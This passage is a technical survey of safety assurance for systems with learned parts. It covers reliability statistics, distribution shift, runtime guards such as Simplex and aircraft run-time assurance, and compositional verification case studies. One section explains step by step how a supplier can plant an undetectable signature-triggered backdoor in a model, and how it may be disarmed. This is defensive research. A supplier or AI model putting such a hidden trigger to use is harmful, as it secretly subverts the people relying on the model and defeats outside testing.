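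Littlewood and colleagues prove that using the old version's failure-rate distribution as the prior for a new version is too optimistic, even when the new version is certainly better. If the old version may have been terrible, the new one may be only mediocre, and a mediocre system passes many tests that a terrible one would fail. Tests without a failure therefore remove less doubt than they would under that prior. In one of their examples, the old version has an expected failure rate of one in a thousand. After the new version passes 100,000 tests without a failure, its expected failure rate is about 9 in a million under that prior, but 26 in a million in their worst case.

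The same reasoning applies when the model's surroundings change but the model does not. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that has driven safely through a winter and now faces a summer in the same city. In its example, the assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous, and 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less. The paper leaves software updates for later work, so these numbers don't cover a change of model and season together.

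Staging also limits how much a team has to claim at once. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes earlier work by Bishop and colleagues on "confidence bootstrapping". The operator first claims only that the system will probably run without failure for a short period. Limiting early use contains the risk, and safe operation during that period supports a stronger prediction for the next one. Early users still face some risk that testing has not ruled out.

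### Inputs that the tests did not contain

These calculations assume that the trials resemble later use. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the camera model fails on 1 in 10,000 approaches in clear air and 1 in 50 in snow. If 1% of the test approaches are snowy, the model's overall failure rate in testing is about 3 in 10,000. In a northern winter with snow on 30% of approaches, the same model fails on about 6 in 1,000, twenty times as often.

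A long record without failures is weak evidence that a system is reliable in rare conditions. If a system completes 3,000 approaches without failure and 1% of them are in snow, only 30 have tested it in snow. Those 30 rule out a failure rate in snow above about 10%, but not a lower one. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to measure the "stress" of a software environment well enough to convert one site's reliability figure into the other's.

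Test trials may not be independent, as with successive images from one drive. Salako (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, shows how an assessor can include doubt about independence in the reliability calculation.

The difference between tests and use matters much more when someone is trying to make the system fail. If one input in a billion makes a model fail, random testing will almost certainly miss it, but someone who finds that input can use it every time. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to attack KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, even though human amateurs can beat the attacker. KataGo had learned from millions of games against itself, and hardly any of them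 contained the odd positions that the attacker aims for. In 2024 Tseng and colleagues tried three defences, and newly trained attackers defeated all of them.

When strangers can reach a component, the team needs to know how much effort it takes to find an input that makes it fail. A failure rate on random inputs doesn't measure this. The team can pay people to search for such inputs, but an unsuccessful search shows only that those people didn't find one with that budget.

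### Equal scores, different models

Even without an attacker, two models with the same test score can behave differently in use. For *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier with the same code and data, changing only the random seed, which sets such things as the starting parameters. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged about 76% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated versions of the images, they averaged about 20%, with a standard deviation of more than 2 points. The team found similar spreads in medical models, including an eye-disease model tested on photographs from a type of camera absent from its training data.

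Their explanation is that many different rules fit the training and test images equally well, and a training run finds one of them by chance. The rules give different outputs only on inputs that the test set lacks. The researchers called such a training process underspecified.

Later results were more encouraging in some respects. *Accuracy on the Line*, published by Miller and colleagues in 2021, compared many models. On many realistic changes of data, such as wildlife photographs from new locations, models with higher ordinary test scores also did better on the new data, in a nearly straight-line relation. An ordinary score is therefore often a good guide to which of two quite different models will do better on new data. The relation broke down on some data, including tissue slides from a hospital that had supplied no training images. In 2022 Teney and colleagues found real data sets on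 which models that did better on familiar data did worse on unfamiliar data.

So retraining the camera model with the same code and data still produces a new version. A matching overall score is weak evidence that the new version is no worse. Supporting the 99% figure in the mileage calculation requires tests in snow, at dusk and behind motorcycles, with enough trials in each.

### A backdoor that no outside test can find

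A dishonest supplier can also build in a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when an input carries a secret trigger. In 2022 Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a supplier can add one that no efficient outside test will find. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a model that approves loans, and the company secretly keeps the power to get any application approved.

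The construction uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone with the matching public key can check. It has three steps:

1. The supplier trains an honest model f and creates a pair of keys.
2. It delivers a model f′ that first checks whether one part of the input, such as the last digits of its numbers, is a valid signature of another part. If so, f′ gives the answer that the supplier wants. Otherwise it gives the same answer as f.
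3. To use the backdoor, the supplier takes any application, changes those digits slightly so that they form a valid signature, and submits it.

The two models differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature. A tester who found such an input without the secret key would have forged a signature. If forgery is infeasible, so is finding the backdoor, even if the tester chooses each query after seeing the previous answers. Any efficient tester's chance of success shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial in the key's length. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, an assumption that much of internet security also relies on.

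The 3/n rule still holds for the backdoored model. Random applications almost never contain a valid signature, so 3,000 clean trials correctly show a low failure rate on random applications, even though the supplier can make the model fail at will.

Someone who reads the code of f′ might notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore gave a second construction, for a simple learning method that uses random features. The supplier tampers only with the random numbers used in training, and the backdoor stays hidden even from someone with the finished model and all the training data. This result relies on a different assumption, that a problem related to lattices is hard, and it covers a much narrower class of models.

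The theorem doesn't imply that backdoors are common, or that every backdoor is this well hidden. The signature trigger needs exact control over digital values, which is easy in an uploaded file and much harder through a car's camera.

A team may be able to disarm a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues developed this idea in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024). Suppose the correct answer is known to be a linear function of the input, so that f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any r. The team picks a random r, queries the model at x + r and at r instead of at x, and subtracts the second answer from the first. With a suitable choice of r, each query looks random by itself, so a trigger in x never reaches the model intact. If the model is right on nearly all random inputs, the difference is very probably the correct answer for x.

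They prove versions of this for cases where the true answer is close to a linear or polynomial function of the input, and for one other mathematically structured class. The team doesn't need access to the model's parameters, but it has to know that the true answer has one of these structures. The distance to a car is not a linear function of pixel values, so the method does not apply to the camera model.

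Cruder cleaning methods apply more widely but give weaker guarantees. The 2022 paper discusses adding random noise to the input and averaging the answers, which can defeat triggers smaller than the noise. The braking car's median filter also protects against a backdoor in the camera model, but an attacker could get around it by waiting for snow.

### What a bounded black box is

Outside testing can still put a useful bound on a black box, provided that the bound states what it depends on. After 3,000 clean approaches, the team could write the following about the camera model:

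- **Operating conditions:** clear air or light rain, behind vehicles at least 1.2 metres wide.
- **Input distribution:** approaches like those that the test fleet met between March and October, with nobody trying to fool the model.
- **Failure:** at any moment of the approach, the distance is wrong by more than 2 metres or arrives more than 100 milliseconds late.
- **Bound:** fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 approaches, with 95% confidence, for this version only.

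The definition of failure needs as much care as the number. Salako and Muhammad show that logs which record failures without their type can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to be cautious. For an emergency brake, a missed hazard and a false alarm are very different failures. False alarms are also hard to count, because once the car has braked, nobody can observe what would have happened if it hadn't. The statement about inputs fails if the model can tell a test from real use, which has become a serious problem for language models.

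The probabilistic contracts of the previous section need a bound of this kind. If each of ten parts must keep its contract on 99.9% of drives, showing this at 95% confidence takes about 3,000 drives without a violation for each part. To be 95% confident in all ten bounds at once, the team can require 99.5% confidence for each, which raises the number to about 5,300 drives per part and is still feasible for a test programme.

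Testing from the outside cannot cover a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say that the limit on what can be validated depends on the system and on the evidence its makers can collect, so their earlier work did not set a fixed ceiling. Cheaper computers have made very long simulated tests possible, although the main doubt is then whether the test equipment and the pass-or-fail judgements are right. In 1993 they had also described a way to rely less on the software. Draft British guidance for nuclear plants told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands, a figure that 30,000 realistic trials without a failure could support. A plant that needed better protection had to get it from separate safety mechanisms.

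## Runtime guards that limit a component in use

A runtime guard is a separate safety mechanism, simple and checked, that monitors a single component in use and overrides it when a limit is near. If the guard can prevent the harm that the component's bad outputs would cause, the component does not need a trustworthy contract.

Suppose the team replaces the braking car's hand-written controller with a learned one that handles the throttle and brakes in all traffic. The learned controller drives more smoothly, but nobody can prove that it will always brake in time.

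### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design for a guard, the Simplex architecture, began as a way to upgrade controllers in running systems. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose researchers had found a way to improve the product. The line manager refused to install the change because the last attempt to change the control software had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars.

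Simplex lets a new version of the software control the machine while an older or simpler version stands by. Majority voting among several copies of the software doesn't allow safe upgrades, because the old copies outvote an upgraded minority, and a bug in an upgraded majority makes the system fail. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applies Simplex to a process that deposits thin films in chip manufacturing. Crenshaw (2008) describes the version that Sha published in 2001 as a general technique for combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

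The design has four parts:

- The new controller performs better, but nobody has shown that it is safe. In the car, this is the learned controller.
- The simple controller performs worse, but engineers have checked it thoroughly. In the car, it brakes fully until the car stops.
- The recoverable region is the set of situations from which the simple controller can still prevent an accident.
- The switching rule passes on the new controller's commands as long as they keep the car in that region. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over.

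The recoverable region excludes some situations in which nothing has gone wrong yet. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything, but no controller can stop it in time. The guard is safe only if it switches to the simple controller while that controller can still recover.

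In one version of the rule that Hobbs and colleagues give, the guard predicts the state that the new controller's command would lead to at the next step. If that state is recoverable, the guard lets the command through. Otherwise, the simple controller acts. A car that starts in the recoverable region never leaves it, because at each step either the guard has checked that the next state is recoverable or the simple controller is in charge and keeps the car in the region. This proof uses no facts about the new controller, so the team can retrain that controller every week without proving the guard safe again.

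Sha and colleagues demonstrated this with a computer that balanced an upright pendulum. Members of the audience rewrote the control software while it ran and put in whatever bugs they liked. According to Sha and colleagues, the changes could improve the pendulum's control but not degrade it. A faulty controller can also do damage without sending a bad command, by using so much processor time that the guard runs late. Their design can prevent this by giving the guard higher priority.

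### When the guard must brake

Suppose the car approaches a stopped car at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The moving car's brakes take 0.5 seconds to respond and then slow it by 6 metres per second every second. It travels 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres before they respond. Braking to a stop from speed v at deceleration a takes v²/2a, which here is 400/12, or 33.3 metres. The guard must therefore act before the gap falls below 43.3 metres. At 10 metres per second it could wait until the gap is 13.3 metres, so the edge of the recoverable region depends on the speed as well as the gap.

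But the guard has only a measurement of the gap. If that measurement can be off by 3 metres, the guard needs a 3-metre margin and must brake at a reading of 46.3 metres. Without the margin, a reading 3 metres too long would delay braking until the true gap was 40.3 metres, and the car would hit the stopped one at 6 metres per second. The margin also makes the guard more intrusive, because when the reading is 3 metres too short, the car starts braking at a true gap of 49.3 metres, 6 metres earlier than necessary.

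The 3-metre limit is a perception contract like the ones in the theory section. With the guard in place, the learned controller no longer needs a contract, but the guard's guarantee assumes that the distance estimate is accurate to within 3 metres, the brakes respond within half a second, and the road allows the full deceleration.

These assumptions can fail even when stated explicitly. *Aero-VPA* (Lee, 2026) derives a similar speed limit for a small drone with a learned controller and proves that the drone will stop before it reaches any fixed obstacle its camera sees in its path. The proof requires braking to begin within a set reaction time, which the software put at 0.53 seconds or less. In simulation, the drone took 0.24 seconds to start responding to a command and then followed it with a further lag of about 0.5 seconds. Lee concludes that the proof does not apply to the tested system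 and treats the speed limit as a rule of thumb.

### Guards that adjust commands

A guard that switches between normal driving and full braking can make the ride unpleasant. If it returns control to the normal controller as soon as the car is recoverable again, the two controllers may alternate rapidly, which can wear out the machinery. Hobbs and colleagues describe one remedy, a latch that keeps the simple braking controller in charge until a release condition holds, such as the car having stopped.

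Other guards change a command only as much as needed to make it safe. Machine learning researchers often use the term "shield" for a guard that blocks or replaces the unsafe actions of a system that learns by trial and reward. A shield can work during training as well as afterwards, so the system does not have to crash to learn to avoid crashes.

For continuous commands such as braking force, a common method uses a control barrier function. This is a function h of the system's state that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The guard allows only commands that satisfy

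dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function that is zero when h is zero. The system may approach the edge, but ever more slowly, and at the edge it may not go further. From the commands that pass, the guard picks the one closest to what the controller asked for.

In the car, h can be the spare distance, meaning the gap minus the braking distance. This example ignores the delay and uses α(h) = 0.5h, with h in metres and time in seconds. At 20 metres per second, the guard does not intervene while the car has more than 40 metres to spare. It requires braking of at least 3 metres per second squared when the spare distance is 20 metres, and the full 6 when it is zero. With α(h) = 2h, the guard would not intervene until the spare distance fell to 10 metres, and would then brake much more sharply. Engineers choose α to balance early, gentle interventions against late, abrupt ones.

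A guard also changes the closed loop that the component works in. *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026) compares two learned controllers for a drone in a maze. The controller trained with a guard of this general kind reached the goal. When the researchers added the guard to the other controller only at deployment, the drone hit no walls but stopped before reaching the goal. So a team that plans to use a guard should probably include it in training, or at least repeat the closed-loop tests after adding it.

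### Guards in aircraft

Aviation engineers call this approach run-time assurance. The standards organisation ASTM International has published a standard practice for it, F3269, which Hobbs and colleagues describe as ASTM's first on using the approach in unmanned aircraft. The first version follows Simplex, with a monitor that can switch from a complex function to one of several recovery functions, such as avoiding the ground, avoiding other aircraft or staying out of closed airspace. The second version also allows guards that filter commands. The approach is attractive for certification because engineers can concentrate the most rigorous checking on the monitor, the switch and the recovery functions, which are much simpler than the component they guard.

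Recovery functions can conflict. If an aircraft is about to hit the ground and enter closed airspace, a guard that handles the more urgent danger first may pull the aircraft up into the closed airspace. Hobbs and colleagues note that a single guard that accounts for both dangers can find a better manoeuvre, but costs more and takes longer to develop.

The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System is a runtime guard in which the pilot is the untrusted controller. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up, and starts that recovery when the predicted path comes too close to the terrain. In May 2016 it saved a student pilot who had passed out in a turn and was diving towards the Arizona desert.

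Its designers ranked its requirements in this order: "do no harm", "do not interfere", "prevent collisions". The reason was practical, as one pilot told researchers that a single false alarm would probably make pilots switch the system off. The designers therefore asked test pilots to fly toward the ground and pull up when they felt they had to, and used the results to set the guard to act later than an alert pilot would.

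*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a guard based on barrier functions on the X-62A, a modified F-16 with its own separate safety limits. The guard blends the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre, giving the backup more weight as the aircraft nears a limit. In September 2024, a human pilot deliberately tried to break limits on height, position and g-force, and the guard completed all 14 test points. In one test that combined all three kinds of limit, the guard began taking over after about 100 seconds, returned control at about 150 seconds when the pilot turned away, and intervened again at about 180 seconds.

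The guard had some drawbacks. The measured g-force overshot its limit by fractions of a g because the guard used a simplified model of how the aircraft responds. When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control shifted between pilot and guard. The guard also intervened well before the aircraft reached the altitude floor, which restricted the pilot somewhat. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the bobbing by giving the guard more authority, but chose to leave the pilot more control.

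The guard does not use information about who or what is flying, so these results are relevant to learned pilots too. But they are weak evidence about how often the guard would fail. Even if the tests had been random trials, 14 successes would rule out only a failure rate above about 19%.

### A guarded drone

Lee's drone experiment is larger and uses a learned controller, but it took place only in simulation. The first version of the controller copied an expert almost perfectly on recorded flights, with typical errors of a few hundredths of a metre per second, but failed all 60 of its missions through forests. It had learned to repeat its last command, which works well on an expert's recorded flight but badly when the controller is flying the drone itself. Retraining it on situations from its own flights raised its success rate to 21%.

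Lee then added a guard without retraining the controller again, and flew the same 180 missions with and without it. With the guard, successful missions rose from 21% to 52%, crashes fell from 72% to 22%, and missions that ran out of time rose from 3% to 23%. The guard thus turned many crashes into successes and some into timeouts. It reduced the danger but did not enforce a limit, since many missions still crashed.

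An earlier version of the guard intervened too much. It slowed the drone to 1 metre per second whenever the drone's neural networks made conflicting predictions about what would happen next. These slowdowns took up 18 seconds of each mission and made flights run out of time, so Lee switched that rule off.

### Where the argument fails

The safety argument for a guard depends on a working fallback, accurate information about the situation, and a limit that someone can write down.

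The fallback can fail when the machine or its surroundings change. On a slippery road that allows braking at only 3 metres per second squared, the car needs 76.7 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If the guard still waits until 43.3 metres, the car hits the stopped one at about 14 metres per second. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can also change how a machine responds, so that the original fallback no longer controls it. The fallback itself must also be safe. Full braking is dangerous with a lorry close behind, and an aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air, so its fallback may be to circle in a safe place. In a trial of the first version of Lee's guard, 10 of the 11 crashes happened while the guard was flying the drone.

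Most of those crashes also involved the camera's narrow view. It covered 73 degrees in front of the drone, and the guard steered the drone into obstacles beside or behind it. Lee's later version stored what the camera had recorded during the last 15 seconds.

If the braking car's guard reads the same median as the learned controller, both will be wrong when the median is wrong, as in the earlier snow example. Simplex therefore protects the car from a bad driving decision but not from a bad camera model. The team could connect the guard directly to the radar, which still has a contract in snow, though only behind wide vehicles. It could also let the guard act on the shortest of the three readings, though this would cause more false alarms.

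A guard with faulty information can cause an accident. If an F-16's navigation unit failed, the ground-collision guard might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The guard therefore must not act when a system it relies on has failed. Hobbs and colleagues ask "who checks the checker?", since a second guard would need a third to check it. The usual answer is to keep the guard simple enough to verify. Hobbs and colleagues also advise against a guard when a simple controller could do the whole job, because the guard adds cost and more parts that can fail.

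A limit is easy to specify for a gap in metres but hard to specify for a component whose output is text. Zheng and colleagues, who place a Simplex guard around machines that use large general-purpose models, call for independent checks of a model's outputs "wherever correctness can be formally specified". A program can check that a dose in a language model's medical answer is below a listed maximum, but no program can calculate how close the answer is to misleading a patient, so the guard has no measure of how near the limit is. A software agent's permissions are easier to limit, because a program can recognise an attempt to delete a file.

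A team could use a second language model to check the answers. That guard would also be a learned component with its own failure rate to measure, and it might make the same mistakes as the first model. The fallback is also less clear than in a car, which can brake. Refusing to answer could be dangerous when, for example, a parent asks what to do about a child who has just swallowed bleach.

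## Computed case studies: checking a system part by part

Several research groups have modelled a system that includes a learned part and calculated a guarantee for the whole system from evidence about its parts. Their results show how much work a contract can save and which calculations a team has to repeat after changing a part. The results are weaker evidence about real machines, because nearly all of these systems exist only as simulations or mathematical models.

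### The braking car

The braking car of the earlier sections is a case study for ScenicProver, a tool that Vin and colleagues built to combine different kinds of evidence. They used three kinds for the car:

- **Assumptions.** The radar is accurate to within 0.1 metres behind vehicles at least 1.8 metres wide, and the laser is equally accurate in air free of rain and snow. Full braking slows the car by a set amount with probability at least 99%.
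- **Proofs.** The median filter works as described, and a safety rule always brakes fully when the measured gap is too short. Lean, a proof checker, verified both.
- **Simulations.** These cover the perception system in the conditions that the sensor guarantees leave out.

In 35% of the simulated traffic scenes, the air is clear and the vehicle ahead is wide. The median filter then makes any camera error harmless, so the perception system needs no simulation there. Vin and colleagues could therefore use all 8 hours of computing time on the other 65%. They guaranteed, with 99.8% confidence, that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of cases. Simulating the perception system in all conditions for 8 hours gave only 91.55%, and ScenicProver exceeded that figure within 15 minutes.

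The rule behind this result is called a weak merge. Suppose one contract covers a share q of all cases and holds there with probability at least p₁, while a second covers the remaining cases and holds there with probability at least p₂. The merged contract holds with probability at least

q·p₁ + (1 − q)·p₂.

The counting rule from the theory section, p₁ + p₂ − 1, applies when both contracts must hold, but a merge needs only one of them in each case. For the car's perception system, the proof gives p₁ = 1 and the simulations give p₂ = 0.9334, so the merged bound is 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.9334, or about 95.7%.

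ScenicProver doesn't require q in advance. It draws a random scene and checks whether the proof covers that weather and width of the vehicle ahead. If so, the tool counts a pass without simulating the scene. Otherwise it runs a simulation, which takes about 7 seconds. In 8 hours it counted 5,519 valid runs but simulated only 3,643 of them, which gave a bound of 95.59% for perception. Subtracting 1 point for the brakes leaves 94.59%. The shortcut works only for conditions that are fixed when a run starts. If snow could begin halfway through, the tool would have to simulate the run to determine whether the proof applied.

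The comparison with the 91.55% baseline shows only what the sensor guarantees add, because the baseline also relies on the proved safety rule and the assumptions about the brakes.

Vin and colleagues' published logs also contain a discrepancy. When they simulated all conditions, the perception system failed in 220 of 3,594 valid runs, or 6.1%. The merged count has 197 failures in 5,519 runs, or 3.6%. Both figures estimate the same failure rate, but they differ by about five standard errors, far more than chance would explain. Skipping runs that cannot fail should make the estimate more precise without lowering it, and the extra precision accounts for only about half a point of the three-point gain. Perhaps some of the 220 failures happened in clear air behind wide vehicles, which would mean the simulated radar or laser sometimes breaks the guarantee the proof assumes. The proof would still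 be valid, but 94.59% would be a bound for a car with better sensors than the simulated one.

Vin and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their guarantee holds for the simulated car, and they leave the gap between simulation and reality to later work. The sensors are simple models that add errors to the true distance. The camera model adds a little random noise, so the case study runs no trained network. The contract covers speeds up to 5.4 metres per second (19 km/h). Multiplying the confidence levels requires independent evidence, as the theory section explained. Vin and colleagues have not yet tried the method on an industrial system.

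### A drone in wind

The second case study is a simulated drone that flies along a wall in wind. It must stay more than 1 metre from the wall and the floor, and it must move closer whenever it is far away. The drone has two position sensors, one that uses satellites and one that tracks features on the ground with a camera. The satellite sensor's error is assumed to be at most 0.3 metres when reception is good, and the camera sensor's error is assumed to be within the same limit when the wind is light.

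All the assumed conditions hold in 53% of the scenes. Vin and colleagues proved the contract for those scenes and simulated the whole drone in the rest. After 8 hours the bound was 99.81%, compared with 99.61% for simulating every kind of scene, both at 99.9% confidence.

The drone never failed, so the entire gain comes from the number of runs. If n runs produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 6.9/n at 99.9% confidence. The ordinary test had 1,752 runs, which gives a limit of 0.39%. The merged count had 3,718 runs, of which the tool simulated only 1,738, and gives a limit of 0.19%. The proofs halved the limit for the same computing time.

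Proofs also take human time, though less than before. Vin and colleagues spent a long time writing the car's proofs by hand, while Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, wrote the drone's proofs in a few minutes. ScenicProver uses the contracts to generate the statements that need proof, and Lean checks the proofs, so nobody has to trust the agent that wrote them.

### Leaving the vision network out

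A team can also start from the rest of the system and calculate what the learned part would have to do to keep the whole system safe. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), by Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues from NASA, Carnegie Mellon University and Boeing, does this for an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. The system's vision network, TaxiNet, uses a picture of the taxiway to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and that line. A controller then steers the aircraft straight, left or right. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction.

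The calculation leaves out the camera and the network:

1. The researchers model the controller and the aircraft as a finite set of states, with positions and headings grouped into bands. The estimates may take any value, however wrong.
2. A program marks the states in which the aircraft has left the taxiway or turned too far. It works backwards to find every estimate that would make such a state unavoidable.
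3. It forbids those estimates and allows all others.

The result is the weakest assumption that keeps the aircraft safe. In the model, a network is safe if and only if it satisfies this assumption. The calculation doesn't use the network, so it doesn't depend on the network's size.

The assumption allows many errors. If the aircraft is well to the right of the line and pointing further right, the network may wrongly report that the aircraft is near the centre or that it is pointing straight ahead, but not both. The controller still turns left if only one of these errors occurs. Păsăreanu and colleagues use such rules as test criteria for single images, and their industrial partner uses them to work out requirements for the network. This partly answers the specification problem from the theory section, because the rules come from the aircraft's needs and don't require anyone to define a centre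 line in pixels. Testers still need to know the aircraft's true position in each test image.

The true position is unknown during operation, so the researchers computed a second, stricter assumption that refers only to the sequence of estimates, which lets a runtime guard check it. With three position bands and three heading bands, the model of the controller and aircraft has 99 states and the assumption has only 7. With 101 position bands, the model has 92,709 states and the assumption has 301. A laptop computed this larger assumption in 82 seconds.

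The guarantee depends on a very simple model of the aircraft, in which only the controller's commands can move the aircraft sideways. A broken network that always outputs "centred and pointing straight" therefore satisfies the assumption if the aircraft starts that way. On a real taxiway, a bend or a crosswind could carry the aircraft off the pavement without triggering the guard.

### Putting the network back

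To find how often the guard would intervene, the researchers needed data from the network itself. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images from their industrial partner and recorded how often it gave each estimate for each true position and heading. They then replaced the camera and network in the model with this table of error rates.

The network chose the right one of the three position bands 96% of the time when the aircraft was near the centre, but only 32% of the time when it was well to the left. The rest of the time, it reported that the left-lying aircraft was in the centre. A model checker, a program that examines every possible run of a model, confirmed that the guarded aircraft never broke either safety rule. But guards often achieve safety by making a system less available, and this one stops the aircraft when the estimates violate the assumption. The chance of such a stop approached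 100% as the taxiing time grew, though it rose much more slowly with a more accurate network.

The same group also calculated the risk without this guard in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023). With five position bands, TaxiNet was right on 62% of images for position and 70% for heading. The researchers then added a different runtime check, which looks for activity patterns inside the network that are linked to large errors. On the 82% of images that passed, accuracy rose to 66% for position and 76% for heading, and the calculated chance of leaving the taxiway fell. This check would not work on a black-box network. The calculation assumes that the images are representative and that conditions stay the same.

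Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, showed how much that last assumption matters. They split the images by lighting. TaxiNet's heading estimates were 91% accurate in bright images and 54% accurate in dark ones. They then calculated the worst-case chance of an error during two stretches of 20 time steps each, for an aircraft that very probably starts centred and straight:

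| Lighting | Chance of leaving the safe range |
| --- | --- |
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| All images pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is ten times too high for a bright day and much too low for a dark one. To get the separate figures, Watson and colleagues summarised each lighting condition once, recording where the aircraft is likely to end up from each starting state. They could then chain the summaries in any order without repeating the analysis. They advise taking the probabilities "with a grain of salt" because the model is so abstract.

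These figures could be too optimistic because the model draws each step's error independently, while a skid mark may stay in view and cause errors several times in a row. When the aircraft is well to the left, the chance that the network reports the centre twice in a row is 46% in the model (0.68 × 0.68), but it could be close to 68% if the same mark causes both errors.

An error table gives a probability even for a bad network, but Watson and colleagues point out that a contract gives none when the learned part fails to meet it. The perception contracts that Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues described in 2023 have this limitation. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* formally defines such a contract as a set of permitted outputs for each true state. The safety proof makes no assumption about how often each output occurs, so it covers persistent errors, but a single output outside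 the permitted set removes the guarantee.

### Training parts to meet a contract

The studies so far check an already trained network. Klukas and Neary (2026), in *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams*, write the contracts first and then train each part to meet its contract. In one example, three agents move through a maze like a chess knight, rook and king. They must step on pressure plates to open gates so that the king can reach a throne.

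The program splits the task into single events, such as pressing the blue plate. Each event has a contract with a time limit and a required success probability. The program assigns an agent to the event and trains it while the others stand still, then measures how often it succeeds. If the agent falls short, the program trains it further, picks a different agent or changes the plan. For example, the king reached one plate in only 1% of attempts, so the program switched the team to another route. It later moved two tasks on that route to the knight.

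On three other small grid puzzles, with five training runs each, teams trained this way succeeded in every final test. Comparable methods needed about 7 to 11 times as much training time.

Klukas and Neary define the success probability for the worst state the agent might have to start in, so that a contract doesn't depend on one mix of inputs. If a new knight finishes its task in an unusual but permitted position, the rook's contract still applies from there.

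They have not shown that their trained agents meet this stricter definition. The success rates come from test runs, and Klukas and Neary note that they are not certified worst-case bounds. Their argument also requires that only one event is in progress at a time and that waiting agents don't interfere. The parts of a braking car all act at once, so the result does not directly apply to the car. The agents in the maze and the puzzles learned simple lookup tables, which are far easier to train and test than vision networks.

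### What survives a change

These case studies let us work out which proofs and test results a team could keep after replacing one part. A proof still holds if it never used the replaced part or used only a guarantee that the new part also meets. Replacing a part can more easily invalidate test results.

| Change | What the team can keep | What it must redo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New camera model in the car | The proofs for clear air and wide vehicles, and for the safety rule | All simulations in other conditions |
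| New radar with the same guarantee | The same proofs | The same simulations, because the new radar may make different errors outside its guarantee |
| New everyday throttle controller in the car | The same proofs | Strictly, the perception simulations too |
| New vision network in the aircraft | The weakest assumption | The error table and the risk calculation |
| New steering controller in the aircraft | The error table | The weakest assumption and the risk calculation |
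| New agent for one event in the maze | The other agents and their contracts | Training and testing of the new agent |

The throttle controller is a surprising entry because it isn't part of the perception system. Vin and colleagues write that after a change, only the changed components need new tests or proofs. But in their formal theory, each probability refers to complete runs of the whole car. A controller that follows other vehicles more closely gives the sensors a different mix of distances to measure, so their old failure rate may no longer apply. The team would need a separate argument that the difference is small.

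The taxiing studies avoid this problem by recording errors in a table, separately for each position and heading. A new controller may bring the aircraft to the left edge more often, but the table already contains the network's error rate there. The table remains valid as long as errors depend only on position, heading and lighting. A controller that shakes the aircraft and blurs the images would break that condition.

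Păsăreanu and colleagues came closest to testing a replacement when they compared two networks of different accuracy under the same guard. The assumption stayed the same, and they had to recalculate only the probability of a stop. With a perception contract, the old safety proof still applies to a replacement network if its outputs stay within the permitted sets.

A new environment can invalidate evidence even when every part of the system stays the same. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) therefore adds a validation step. Its method builds a description of the perception system from sample runs, computes a safety guarantee from that description, and then checks offline whether the guarantee holds in a deployment setting.

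Contracts also save less retesting than the car's results might suggest. All 8 hours of simulation covered conditions where the camera could affect the result. If the team retrains the camera model, it keeps the proofs, which took the most human effort, but it must repeat all 8 hours to get the same precision again.

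## Controlled experiments: swapping one learned component

When the braking car's team retrains its camera model, it has to repeat 8 hours of simulation, even if the new model is more accurate. This is because improving one component can make the whole system worse. Sculley, Holt and colleagues, most of them at Google, warned of this in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), writing that in learned systems "changing anything changes everything". They called the cause entanglement, meaning that changing one learned component alters how well the others work.

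Their warning came from professional experience. Other researchers have since tested it by replacing one learned component in a system, controlling what happens to the rest, and measuring the whole system's performance.

### A better depth estimator and a worse car detector

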